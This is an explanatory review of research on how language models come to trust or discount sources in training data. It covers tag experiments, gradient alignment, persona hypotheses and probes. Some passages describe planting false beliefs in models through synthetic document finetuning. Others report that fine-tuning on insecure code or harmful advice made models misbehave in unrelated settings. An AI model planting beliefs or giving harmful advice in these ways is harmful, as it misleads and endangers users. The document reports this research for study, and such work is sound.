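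Li and colleagues also trained another model on biographies with the newspaper's name moved from the start to the end. For four newspapers, two from each group, they averaged each model's internal representations over the tokens of a biography and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The two groups formed separate clusters when the name came at the start, but the plot showed no separation between them when it came at the end.

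This is partly because these models process text from left to right, so the representation of a token can depend only on what came before it. A name at the start of the biography can affect how the model processes every later word, but a name at the end cannot affect the words before it. The architecture does not explain why two different newspapers with similar records should end up close together, so the model must have learned that from the data.

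The comparison concerns internal representations, so it does not directly show which facts the model would favor. If the pattern extends to learning, a newspaper's name would have more effect at the top of an article than in a closing credit, and a citation placed after a claim might have little effect. The tag effect also weakened or vanished when the tag came last, which fits this pattern but does not prove that it extends to learning.

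### From fine-tuning to pretraining

These experiments show that fine-tuning can create, erase and reverse a preference between sources, but not that pretraining created the preference for formal text in the same way. That preference could have other causes. For example, pretraining corpora may contain far more biographical facts in newspaper prose than in novels, which would give a model more practice at extracting facts from newspapers. To settle the question, researchers would have to train models from scratch on corpora that differed only in how often each style agreed with the rest of the corpus. Li and colleagues say they did not run such an experiment because of the cost, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to real data.

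As with the tags, the fine-tuning data make a source's record unusually easy to learn, because the conflicting biographies cover the same few facts about the same people. In a pretraining corpus, the evidence about a newspaper is scattered among billions of documents, most of which neither confirm nor contradict anything it published. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied corpus makes a particular fact harder to retrieve, but may also give the model a richer body of knowledge for the fact to fit into.

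In a related experiment, where models had to act on descriptions of chatbots, they made the fine-tuning data slightly more realistic by mixing in ordinary web text. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the data. However, that experiment had no competing sources, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would still learn which outlet to follow.

### A newer test with well-known institutions

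A more recent experiment gives reason to doubt that the names of respected sources matter much. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document finetuning, further training on generated documents that all assert or imply a chosen claim. One of their false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, ten times the size of the Llama 2 model in the biography experiments. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

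To test the effect of credibility, they had Anthropic's model Claude revise the finished documents in four ways:

- replace the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones
- replace them with believable fictional ones
- remove all affiliations and other marks of credibility
- replace technical language with everyday language

The first three versions produced about the same level of belief in the false claims. Everyday language lowered belief on some tests, which fits the preference for formal text. But the drop was largest on a test that contained highly technical language, so a mismatch in wording may account for some of it. Slocum and colleagues add that rewriting the documents in everyday language also often made them more generic.

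Other features of the documents mattered far more. The researchers took a set of poor documents, some with unfilled placeholders where a name should have been, and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Belief in the claim rose substantially when the documents stated it more directly or contradicted its background story less. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

The result does not contradict the biography experiments, because the setting was different. All 40,000 documents supported the same claim, and that much repetition may have brought belief close to its ceiling regardless of the apparent source. The fine-tuning data also gave the model no way to learn that one institution was more reliable than another. It had only the reputations it had learned in pretraining, which apparently made no difference.

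Ignorance of those reputations probably doesn't explain this, because *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models favor sources with better reputations when the conflicting claims are in the prompt. A model may be able to use a source's reputation when it reads a document in its prompt, even if that reputation doesn't make it learn more from the same document in training. Slocum and colleagues did not test documents from a famous institution against an equal number of conflicting documents from an obscure one. That test would be closer to the conditions in which Li and colleagues found that style mattered.

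## The gradient alignment explanation

After stage one of the tag experiment, a gradient step on "qwerty bgn Darwin" improved the model's answers about bgn more than a step on "asdfgh qwe Curie" improved its answers about qwe. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* proposes one possible explanation, gradient alignment, which is the degree to which two training examples push the weights the same way. If so, stage one aligns the gradients of definitions that have the reliable tag and the gradients of the related questions, so a later step on such a definition also improves the answers.

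### How a step on one document changes the loss on another

Call the gradients of two documents g₁ and g₂, each with one number per weight, and the learning rate η. A training step on document 1 changes the weights by −ηg₁. If the step is small, each weight changes the loss on document 2 by roughly the distance the weight moved times the matching number in g₂. Adding this up over all the weights gives

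change in loss on document 2 ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two gradients and adds the results. Training on document 1 also lowers the loss on document 2 if the dot product is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. The formula is a first-order approximation because it ignores how the gradients change as the weights change.

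Suppose a network has only two weights and is trained with a learning rate of 0.01. The question about each alias has the gradient (2, 1), and the two definitions have the gradients in this table.

| Definition | Gradient | Dot product with the question's gradient | Change in the definition's own loss | Change in the question's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag | (3, 1) | 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
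| Unreliable tag | (−1, 3) | −1×2 + 3×1 = 1 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

A step on a definition lowers that definition's own loss by η times the dot product of its gradient with itself, and this dot product is 10 in both cases. The network therefore learns to predict both definitions equally quickly, but the step on the reliable-tag definition lowers the loss on the question seven times as much. In the tag experiment, too, the training losses were nearly identical but the answers differed.

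Researchers often divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients to get the cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the example it is 0.99 for the reliable tag and 0.14 for the unreliable tag. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) gives the usual reason for dividing: a few training examples have very large gradients, which inflate their dot products with everything else.

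*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method based on the same formula for finding the training examples behind a prediction. TracIn adds up the dot products at several saved points in training. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the underlying theory makes the unrealistic assumptions of one example per batch and plain gradient descent. Both assumptions also matter for the tag experiment.

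### Why small batches might align gradients

The formula shows what alignment does but not why training would produce it. To explain why, Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a result from *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021). Stochastic gradient descent is the usual training method, which computes each step from a small batch of data instead of the whole dataset.

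Suppose a model takes one gradient step on batch 1 and then one on batch 2. The first step moves the weights, which slightly changes the gradient of batch 2. Averaged over both orders of the batches, the two steps end in a slightly different place from two steps of the same size on all the data. The difference is a small extra movement towards weights where the squared distance between the batch gradients, ‖g₁ − g₂‖², is smaller.

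Smith and colleagues proved a general version. On average over the possible orders of the batches, training behaves as if it were minimizing a modified loss:

modified loss = L + (η/4) ‖G‖² + (N − B)/(N − 1) × (η/4B) × S

L is the average loss over all N training examples, G is its gradient, and B is the number of examples in a batch. S is the spread of the gradients, meaning the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and G. These extra terms come from taking steps of finite size, and nobody adds them to the loss.

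The last term shrinks as batches grow. With 16,000 training documents and a fixed learning rate, increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 makes it about 21 times smaller. When every step uses all the data, B equals N and the term is zero.

Smith and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier by adding the penalty to the loss explicitly. When the learning rate was too low to produce much of an implicit penalty, the explicit one raised test accuracy. It worked best at a strength of 1/64, which was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty, as the theory would suggest. However, the proof assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches in the dataset is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". The proof also describes the average over many runs rather than any single run.

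Low spread is not quite the same as alignment, because

‖g₁ − g₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² − 2 (g₁ · g₂)

Training can make this smaller by aligning the two gradients or just by shrinking both of them.

### The link to deliberate meta-learning

Gradient alignment also matters in methods that train a network to learn quickly. One of these, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps on some examples of a new task lower the loss on other examples of that task. Reptile, a simpler method, repeatedly picks a task, takes several ordinary gradient steps on it, and moves the starting weights partway towards the resulting weights.

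*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) shows that when the steps are small, the weight updates in MAML and Reptile both contain two terms. One lowers the average loss, as ordinary training does. The other, the alignment term, increases the dot product between the gradients of different batches from the same task. With two steps per task, the alignment term is four times as strong in MAML as in Reptile, relative to the ordinary term.

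"On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms" illustrates the result with a network learning sine waves of random height and phase. The average of all these waves is zero everywhere, so ordinary training on all of them would only teach the network to predict a flat line. Reptile also produces starting weights that give roughly a flat line, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, the network reproduces the whole wave. Two networks can therefore make nearly the same predictions and still learn very differently from the same examples. Similarly, the model in the tag experiment handles new definitions differently because of the weights it had after stage one.

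Nichol and colleagues suggest that ordinary stochastic gradient descent automatically makes a "MAML-like update", but they leave open to what extent. The effect is probably much weaker than in a method designed to produce it, such as Reptile. Reptile takes several steps in a row on one task, while the batches in the tag experiment mix definitions and questions about many aliases. Ordinary training also fails to find a useful starting point in the sine-wave example.

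Researchers have also deliberately used meta-learning to change how models absorb text. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes a way to train a language model so that a gradient step on a statement has much the same effect as putting the statement in the prompt. After a step on "Bob works at Best Buy", for example, the model should be able to say whether Bob works at an electronics store. The tag experiment had no training objective for what the model should learn from a gradient step.

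### The two-part hypothesis

Krasheninnikov and colleagues combine these ideas into a hypothesis with two parts:

1. During stage one, training moves the model to weights where the gradients of reliable-tag definitions are more aligned with those of their questions than the gradients of unreliable-tag definitions are.
2. In stage two, a step on a new reliable-tag definition therefore also shifts the model's answers in the direction of that definition. A step on a new unreliable-tag definition does so less.

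The difference between the tags in stage one would come from a conflict between the implicit penalty, which favors alignment everywhere, and the training loss. Aligning "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" with the questions about xyz doesn't conflict with the training loss, because the answers fit Cleopatra. Aligning "asdfgh abc Socrates" with the questions about abc does, because those answers fit Newton.

The hypothesis also has to explain why alignment carries over to aliases that are new to the model. Presumably this happens because a definition's gradient depends on how the network processes the whole line, including the tag, and new definitions have the same tag and template as old ones. The hypothesis leaves open which parts of the network would be responsible.

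### What the alignment measurements show

To test the hypothesis, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradient of each new alias's definition with the gradients of its questions. They did this after stage one but before stage two, when the model had not yet trained on any text about these aliases. Over ten runs, both the dot products and the cosine similarities were higher on average for definitions with the reliable tag.

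They compared each definition only with its own questions. Comparing all pairs of documents was infeasible because each gradient for this model has 2.8 billion numbers. At four bytes per number, that is about 11 gigabytes, so even a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only a few gradients.

The result supports the second part of the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. By the first-order formula, a step on a definition improves the answers to its questions only if the dot product is positive, and a larger improvement needs a larger dot product. Researchers who know that the model learns more from reliable-tag definitions should therefore expect higher alignment for them, whatever the cause. The measurement does show that the difference exists before stage two and concerns the direction of the gradients as well as their length, but it doesn't show what produced the difference.

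For example, the model might store reliable-tag definitions in a part of the network that it also uses to answer questions. A gradient step there would change the answers, and the gradients would be aligned even if small batches did not cause the alignment. Selective retrieval, the hypothesis that a model stores all claims but learns to draw only on those from useful sources, could therefore produce the same measurements.

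Another measurement in the paper fits the hypothesis poorly. The implicit penalty acts on the spread of the gradients, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also measured the squared distance between the gradients of definitions and questions. For the aliases from stage one, the distance was smaller with the reliable tag, as expected. For the new aliases, it was about the same for both tags or larger with the reliable one.

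They attribute this to the gradients being longer with the reliable tag. In the two-weight example, doubling the reliable-tag gradient from (3, 1) to (6, 2) leaves its cosine similarity with the question's gradient at 0.99 but raises the squared distance from 1 to 17, which is more than the 13 for the badly aligned gradient (−1, 3). This explains the numbers, but the quantity in the theorem by Smith and colleagues still did not differ in the predicted direction where it mattered most.

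Later work on tracing training data gives another reason to be cautious about raw alignment. One test in *DATE-LM* (2025) was to find the ten training examples, out of 6,708, that supported a given fact. With the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, ranking the examples by dot product put 11% of the supporting ones in the top 50, and ranking them by cosine similarity put 23% there. BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words, put 78% there. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the average scores on one test were 0.00 for the dot product, 0.04 for cosine similarity and 0.96 for BM25.

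These tests favor word matching, since a document that states a fact usually shares words with a question about it. They also require a method to pick out single documents, whereas the tag experiment compared averages over hundreds of aliases. Still, they show that gradient alignment can be a poor way to identify which document a model learned something from.

Some newer methods estimate a document's causal effect on the model more directly. *Small edits, large models* (2026) compares a gradient-similarity method called TrackStar with one called MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run to estimate how the loss would change if a document were removed. In the tag experiment, such a method could show which stage-one documents made the model treat the two tags differently. MAGIC's scores depend on the order of the training documents, so researchers would need to average them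 over several runs.

### What the batch-size result shows

The other main evidence is that the tag effect shrank as batches grew, as the implicit penalty on spread does in Smith and colleagues' formula. But overall performance fell too, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute the result to the penalty.

Large batches can hurt language models for reasons unrelated to sources. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million weights on a fixed amount of text, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. With each of the four optimizers they tried (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), the model did worse as the batches grew. When the amount of text is fixed, larger batches also mean fewer steps. Fewer steps don't fully explain the result of the tag experiment, because its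 models trained until they stopped improving, but its settings may still not have suited large batches.

An experiment with images shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a classifier on 50,000 small pictures. With batches of 128 it reached 95.7% accuracy, but with the whole dataset in each step and otherwise similar settings it reached only 75.4%. They then improved the full-batch training in stages:

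| Full-batch training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings, 300 steps | 75.4% |
| 3,000 steps and a new learning-rate schedule | 87.4% |
| The same, with a limit on the length of the gradient | 93.9% |
| The same, with an explicit gradient penalty and double the learning rate | 95.5% |

The penalty was an explicit version of the one that Smith and colleagues had found in small-batch training. About nine-tenths of the gap had closed before Geiping and colleagues added the penalty, so most of it came from poorly suited settings. Such settings could also be the main reason the tag effect was missing at full batch, in which case the batch-size result would be weak evidence about gradient alignment.

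### The wrong optimizer for the theorem

The theorem by Smith and colleagues applies to plain gradient descent, but the language-model experiments mainly used Adafactor. This optimizer is a memory-saving variant of Adam, the most common optimizer for language models. Adam and Adafactor both divide each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's past gradients were. The image version of the tag experiment used AdamW, another variant of Adam.

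This rescaling changes which gradients count as aligned. Suppose that past gradients for the first weight in the earlier example were ten times as large as those for the second, so the optimizer divides the first weight's step by ten. The reliable-tag definition's effect on the question is now proportional to 6/10 + 1 = 1.6, and the unreliable-tag definition's to −2/10 + 3 = 2.8. The unreliable-tag definition now has the larger effect, even though its raw gradient is much less aligned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured raw gradients, so their results don't directly measure the effect of an Adafactor step.

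Adam also changes the implicit penalty. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2023) found that when each step uses all the data, Adam's usual settings tend to work against small gradients instead of favoring them. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) found that the noise from small batches can counteract this tendency. Batch size therefore matters for Adam as well, and in a broadly similar direction.

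However, the noise in their analysis mainly penalizes the overall size of the gradient. The alignment explanation needs the terms that involve changes in the spread between examples, and these were either small or had no clear direction. Cattaneo and Shigida did not analyse Adafactor separately, and their calculation relies on several simplifications. Nichol and colleagues used Adam for the steps within each task in their experiments, and Reptile still worked. Rescaling therefore doesn't prevent deliberate meta-learning, but the proposed explanation for implicit meta-learning remains unproven when gradients are rescaled.

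### Experiments that could settle it

The simplest test would be to repeat the tag experiment with plain gradient descent, where the theorem does apply. Marek and colleagues found that plain gradient descent competes well with more elaborate optimizers when batches are very small, although many researchers regard it as too slow for language models. If the effect appeared only with Adafactor and Adam, the implicit penalty of plain gradient descent could hardly be its cause.

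Researchers could also vary the batch size in stage one alone. In the published batch-size runs, the models trained on all the data at once, so large batches affected both how they learned about the tags and how they learned the new definitions. If alignment arises in stage one, as hypothesized, large batches there should weaken the effect even when stage two is the same for every model.

A more decisive experiment would follow Geiping and colleagues. Researchers would first adjust full-batch training until the model answered ordinary questions as well as one trained with small batches. If the gap between the tags then returned, poor training had been hiding it, and the implicit penalty would not be necessary. If the gap was still missing, they would add an explicit penalty on the spread of the gradients. A gap that returned only with the penalty would be strong evidence for the first part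 of the hypothesis. Testing this on the number task would take less compute than testing it on Pythia-2.8B, because the number task uses a much smaller model.

To test whether gradient alignment causes the effect, researchers could add a penalty to the stage-one loss that keeps the alignment between definitions and questions equal for the two tags. They would have to apply it only to the stage-one aliases, since forcing equal alignment on the new aliases would remove the effect almost by definition. If the model still learned more from new definitions with the reliable tag, the difference in alignment during stage one could not be the cause. If the effect disappeared, that would not prove alignment was the cause, because the penalty could have changed the model in other ways.

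## The explanation that models infer who is speaking

Gradient alignment describes how a training step on one document changes predictions on another, whoever wrote them. Another explanation is that models infer what kind of writer produced a text because this helps them predict it. For example, someone who claims that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to also claim that the Earth is flat.

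Latent source inference is the hypothesis that a model represents what kind of speaker or source produced a text and uses this to judge whether the text's claims are true. Under this hypothesis, the model in the tag experiment would have learned in stage one that "qwerty" lines come from a truthful source and "asdfgh" lines from an untruthful one. In stage two, it would then have treated "qwerty bgn Darwin" as more likely to be true than "asdfgh qwe Curie".

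### How much a good record should count

Suppose source A agreed with known facts in 9 of 10 cases and source B in 1 of 10, and they now contradict each other about something new. One can use Bayesian reasoning to calculate how strongly to favor A.

Start with a uniform prior, which treats every level of accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each source. After a source has been right s times out of n, the probability that its next claim is right is

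(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 10/12 for A and 2/12 for B. If the sources err independently, the two ways in which exactly one of them can be right have these probabilities:

A right and B wrong: 10/12 × 10/12 = 100/144

B right and A wrong: 2/12 × 2/12 = 4/144

If one of them must be right, the probability that it is A is 100 / (100 + 4), or about 96%. If both could be wrong, as when two sources give different wrong birthplaces, the probability that A is right falls to 100/124, or about 81%, though A is still 25 times as likely as B to be right.

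The amount of evidence matters too. If A had been right in its only known case and B wrong in its only one, the 96% would fall to 80%. A source with no record starts at 50%, so against A and B with their original records, it should lose to A and beat B, each with a probability of about 83%.

Training rewards a language model for predictions that resemble the results of this calculation, though nobody programs the calculation into it. GPT-3's preference for the more reliable of two invented news outlets is consistent with this explanation. The tag experiment is less consistent with it. An ideal reasoner who had seen 1,000 "asdfgh" definitions, all wrong, would give the next one about a 0.1% chance of being right, yet the models internalized even the contradicted definitions to some extent.

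### The persona hypothesis

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models group sources by shared features. Truthful sources such as public health agencies and major newspapers have features in common, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model would learn a truthful "persona" from these features and use it to decide whether to continue a text truthfully. This would work even for sources that rarely appeared in training, which a separate record for each source would not allow.

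Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on Alpaca's internal activations to predict from the question alone whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was about 65%, above random guessing. They suggest that the probe detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it. Either would be evidence of the kind of speaker the text suggests, but it could also just indicate that the question is hard.

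Next they fine-tuned Alpaca on some of the questions and tested it on other, factually unrelated ones. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers, including those from two control runs on ordinary question-answering data.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
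| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (control) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (control) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Learning about blood types and personality cannot teach a model about climate, so something more general must have changed. But the jump from 39% to 74% is weaker evidence than it seems. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could learn to answer "no" without any idea of a truthful speaker. On the separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10. Untruthful fine-tuning had a much clearer effect on that set.

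To find out where a truthful persona might come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations written by invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful agent would usually write that 3 and 2 give 5, and an untruthful agent would usually write that they give 1. They then tested whether the models could predict an agent's answers for an operator they had never seen that agent use.

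When the training data contained agents who were truthful about every operator, the model predicted that a similar agent would be truthful about the new one. When each of the fully observed agents was truthful about only some operators, the model predicted that even the most truthful test agent would get the new operator wrong, because the agent that most resembled that test agent had gotten it wrong. The model therefore generalized truthfulness to new subjects only when truthful sources were recognizable as a group, a condition that may hold only in part on the open web.

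Probes also found both possible answers in the model's activations just before it replied. Even for the least truthful test agent, a probe recovered the true answer 93% of the time, compared with 48% for a control answer. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one to suit the agent.

### Truth without stylistic clues

In the arithmetic data, a label identified each agent. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to separate true statements from false ones without a label or a telltale style, as long as true statements tend to occur together and false ones do too.

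Their small models trained on pairs of statements, such as a capital city followed by a person's nationality. In a share ρ of the pairs both statements were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that notices an error in the first statement should become less confident of the usual answer in the second. With many possible answers, the average saving in loss is

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

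Knowing whether a pair is true provides one bit of information when half the pairs are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to tell true pairs from false ones. They memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but their activations began to separate the two kinds of pair only after about 7,500. The facts came first because a model can recognize an error only by comparing it with something it has already learned.

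Similarly, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. When the researchers shifted its activations in the direction that separates true from false statements, the correct answer tended to become more likely again.

It is less certain whether false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report about a cancelled meeting would contain several "false" events, so this result is poor evidence that inaccurate claims occur together.

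### Reading the tags as evidence

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran and colleagues apply a similar idea to the tag experiment. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. Abduction is out-of-context when the model knows the relevant facts only from training. In their reading, the questions and answers are the observations, and the possible explanations are that a source is reliable or that it isn't. If the answers about xyz fit Cleopatra, the best explanation is that the source identifying xyz as Cleopatra is reliable.

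Their own evidence for such inference is mixed. One of their three invented chatbots, Pangolin, always answers in German. After training on the descriptions and then seeing its own earlier replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% without those replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots from their behaviour, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of them.

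Abduction also covers only half of the tag result. It could explain how a model concludes in stage one that "asdfgh" is unreliable. In stage two there is nothing for abduction to explain, because no question involves qwe. The model instead has to apply its earlier conclusion to a new claim while its weights are changing.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* suggests a simpler reading, in which the model treats the tags as words. After stage one, "qwerty" might mean something like "is" and "asdfgh" "is not". Stage two would then amount to training on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie", so it would be unsurprising that the model links only bgn to the person named. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this interpretation insightful but don't think it would have let anyone predict the result. The training loss didn't require the model to apply these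 meanings to new aliases.

Another control used the literal words "is" and "is not" as tags and trained only on the stage-two definitions. The model internalized the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly for a name, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. The random tags had produced a gap on both types of question, so they had a broader effect than the words they supposedly stood for. One reason may be that the models in the main experiment had practiced answering questions about aliases in stage one, which the control skipped.

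### Selective retrieval and the missing tag

Under the selective retrieval hypothesis, the model would store definitions slightly differently during stage one depending on which of the two tags they had. Because only the "qwerty" definitions help with the training questions, it would learn to retrieve those and not the others. New definitions would be stored alongside older ones with the same tag, so the model would also retrieve the new "qwerty" definitions and not the others.

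Other research makes the parts of this explanation plausible. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* describes some components of a model that store new facts as weight changes and others that query and process them. A model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can then answer that people in his city speak Japanese. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* identifies two routes by which a model retrieves such facts, one while it processes a name and the other just before it answers. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but not use for further inferences in a given task.

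If the model determines at question time whether to rely on a stored claim, its activations should contain some trace of the claim's tag. To test this after stage one, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations as it read a question about an alias. The probe had to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. With the standard order of tag, alias and name, it did no better than guessing. It also could not detect whether the alias had been defined at all.

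When the order was alias, tag, name, the same kind of linear probe could recover the tag. This fits the reversal curse. A model trained on "xyz qwerty Cleopatra" learns to predict the tag (qwerty) from the alias (xyz), so it can later retrieve the tag from the alias alone. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" the tag comes first, so the model isn't trained to predict it from the alias. The reliable tag still had an advantage in both orders, so the effect evidently doesn't require a tag that a linear probe can recover.

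A failed probe is only moderate evidence that the information is absent, since it might be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. But in *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used probes to distinguish early from late aliases, and the probes were right about 63% of the time even after 30 further passes over all the data in mixed order. Probes can therefore detect some lasting facts about a model's training, but the tag in the standard tag experiment does not seem to be one of them.

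Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore propose a refined version, in which the model retrieves answers only from where it stores "qwerty" definitions. For any other alias it would retrieve noise, without identifying which tag the definition had. They find this plausible but can't explain why the model would show no sign of retrieving noise. In this version, the decisive difference arises when the model stores the definition.

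### Why doubt about a speaker would change the weights

It is easy to see why a model that infers who is speaking would read a text sceptically. When the prompt includes the source, the model can recognize it and discount what follows. However, *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that every model it tested was far from perfect at discounting untrustworthy sources. A model can misjudge a source, or it can judge the source correctly and still fail to act on that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that measures these two failures separately.

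Training is harder for the hypothesis to explain, because the loss rewards the model for predicting "Curie" after "asdfgh qwe" however reliable it judges the source to be. Even a model that judged speakers perfectly should learn that this speaker calls qwe Curie. The hypothesis therefore has to explain why the model would associate the claim only with that speaker instead of repeating it about qwe in general.

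Models can learn to speak for someone without adopting their beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe to score statements on a scale where 0 was typical of falsehoods and 1 of truths. After fine-tuning, false claims that the figure would have believed scored only 0.05 higher, and the model defended them only 14% of the time when challenged. A more intensive form of character training raised the probe score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%, so the separation between role and belief is a matter of degree.

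A possible reason lies in how a gradient step works. Consider one table of weights inside the network, which receives a list of activations h and passes on a result. A step on a definition changes the weights in proportion to h. When the same table later receives the activations h′ from a question, its output has changed by

change in output = −η δ (h · h′)

Here η is the learning rate, and δ measures how the definition's loss depends on each output. The step affects the answer only to the extent that the two sets of activations overlap.

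Suppose the question produces the activations (1, 0), a "qwerty" definition produces (0.8, 0.6) and an "asdfgh" definition produces (0.28, 0.96). Both definitions have activations of length 1, so with the same δ the model improves equally at predicting each. But the overlap with the question is 0.8 for the reliable tag and only 0.28 for the unreliable one. If a model represents an untruthful speaker with different activations, what it learns from that speaker will have less effect on its ordinary answers. This would also fit the finding that the effect is weak when the tag comes last, because the tag then comes too late to change how the model predicts the name. Whether tags shift activations this way is untested.

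Studies of unwanted behaviour provide better evidence that the context of a training document can change its lasting effect on the model. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may become harmful in unrelated conversations, but not if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain this by what each response suggests about the character giving it. Writing insecure code unasked suggests a malicious character, while writing it on request suggests an obedient one. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) similarly says the added request "explains away the apparent intent of the data".

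*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this mathematically by comparing the log probability of a response with and without the request. If the request alone makes the response much more likely, less of the training signal is left to change the model's general character. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to the tags, because the names were equally hard to predict after both. The tag must have changed what the training affected rather than how much there was to learn.

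O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested the closest parallel to the tags in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to a 120-billion-weight model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents saying that the token marks a "quarantine" context in which AI systems may behave badly. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Using the same wording in the prompt did not help a model that had never learned what it meant.

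As in the tag experiment, a string that got its meaning in one stage of training changed what the model learned in the next. However, the result did not hold reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion weights, and prompts resembling those from training brought back some of the bad behaviour. The documents also stated what the token meant, whereas the tags got their meaning only from a record of being right or wrong.

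### Comparing the two explanations

The table sets the predictions of latent source inference and gradient alignment beside the results of the tag experiment.

| Test | If the model infers the source | If small batches align gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | No change, provided the model learns equally well | Weaker effect | Weaker effect, but worse answers overall |
| Probe for the tag at question time | Succeeds if the model judges claims then, but may fail if it judged them in training | No need to succeed | Fails in the standard word order, succeeds with the alias first |
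| Tag with no record | Falls between the reliable and unreliable tags | No clear prediction | Beats the reliable tag in two-stage training, loses to it in joint training |

The batch-size result is only weak evidence for gradient alignment, because much else went wrong with large batches. The probe result is evidence against the idea that the model checks a claim's source when it answers, but it doesn't show whether the source mattered during training.

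In two-stage training, a new tag with no track record beat the reliable one on direct naming questions, which contradicts the Bayesian ranking. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on all the data together, so that both tags appeared from the start, the model internalized definitions with the reliable tag more than those whose tag had no record. This is some evidence that the models learned to trust a good source as well as to distrust a bad one, and that the new tag's novelty had hidden this trust in two-stage training.

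A literal belief about speakers can't fully explain the effect, which also appeared in a network that classified images of handwritten digits and had never seen human text. At most, that network could have learned that a certain pattern of squares marks examples whose labels are useful elsewhere. For language models, "speaker" may likewise be a convenient name for any group of documents with a shared track record.

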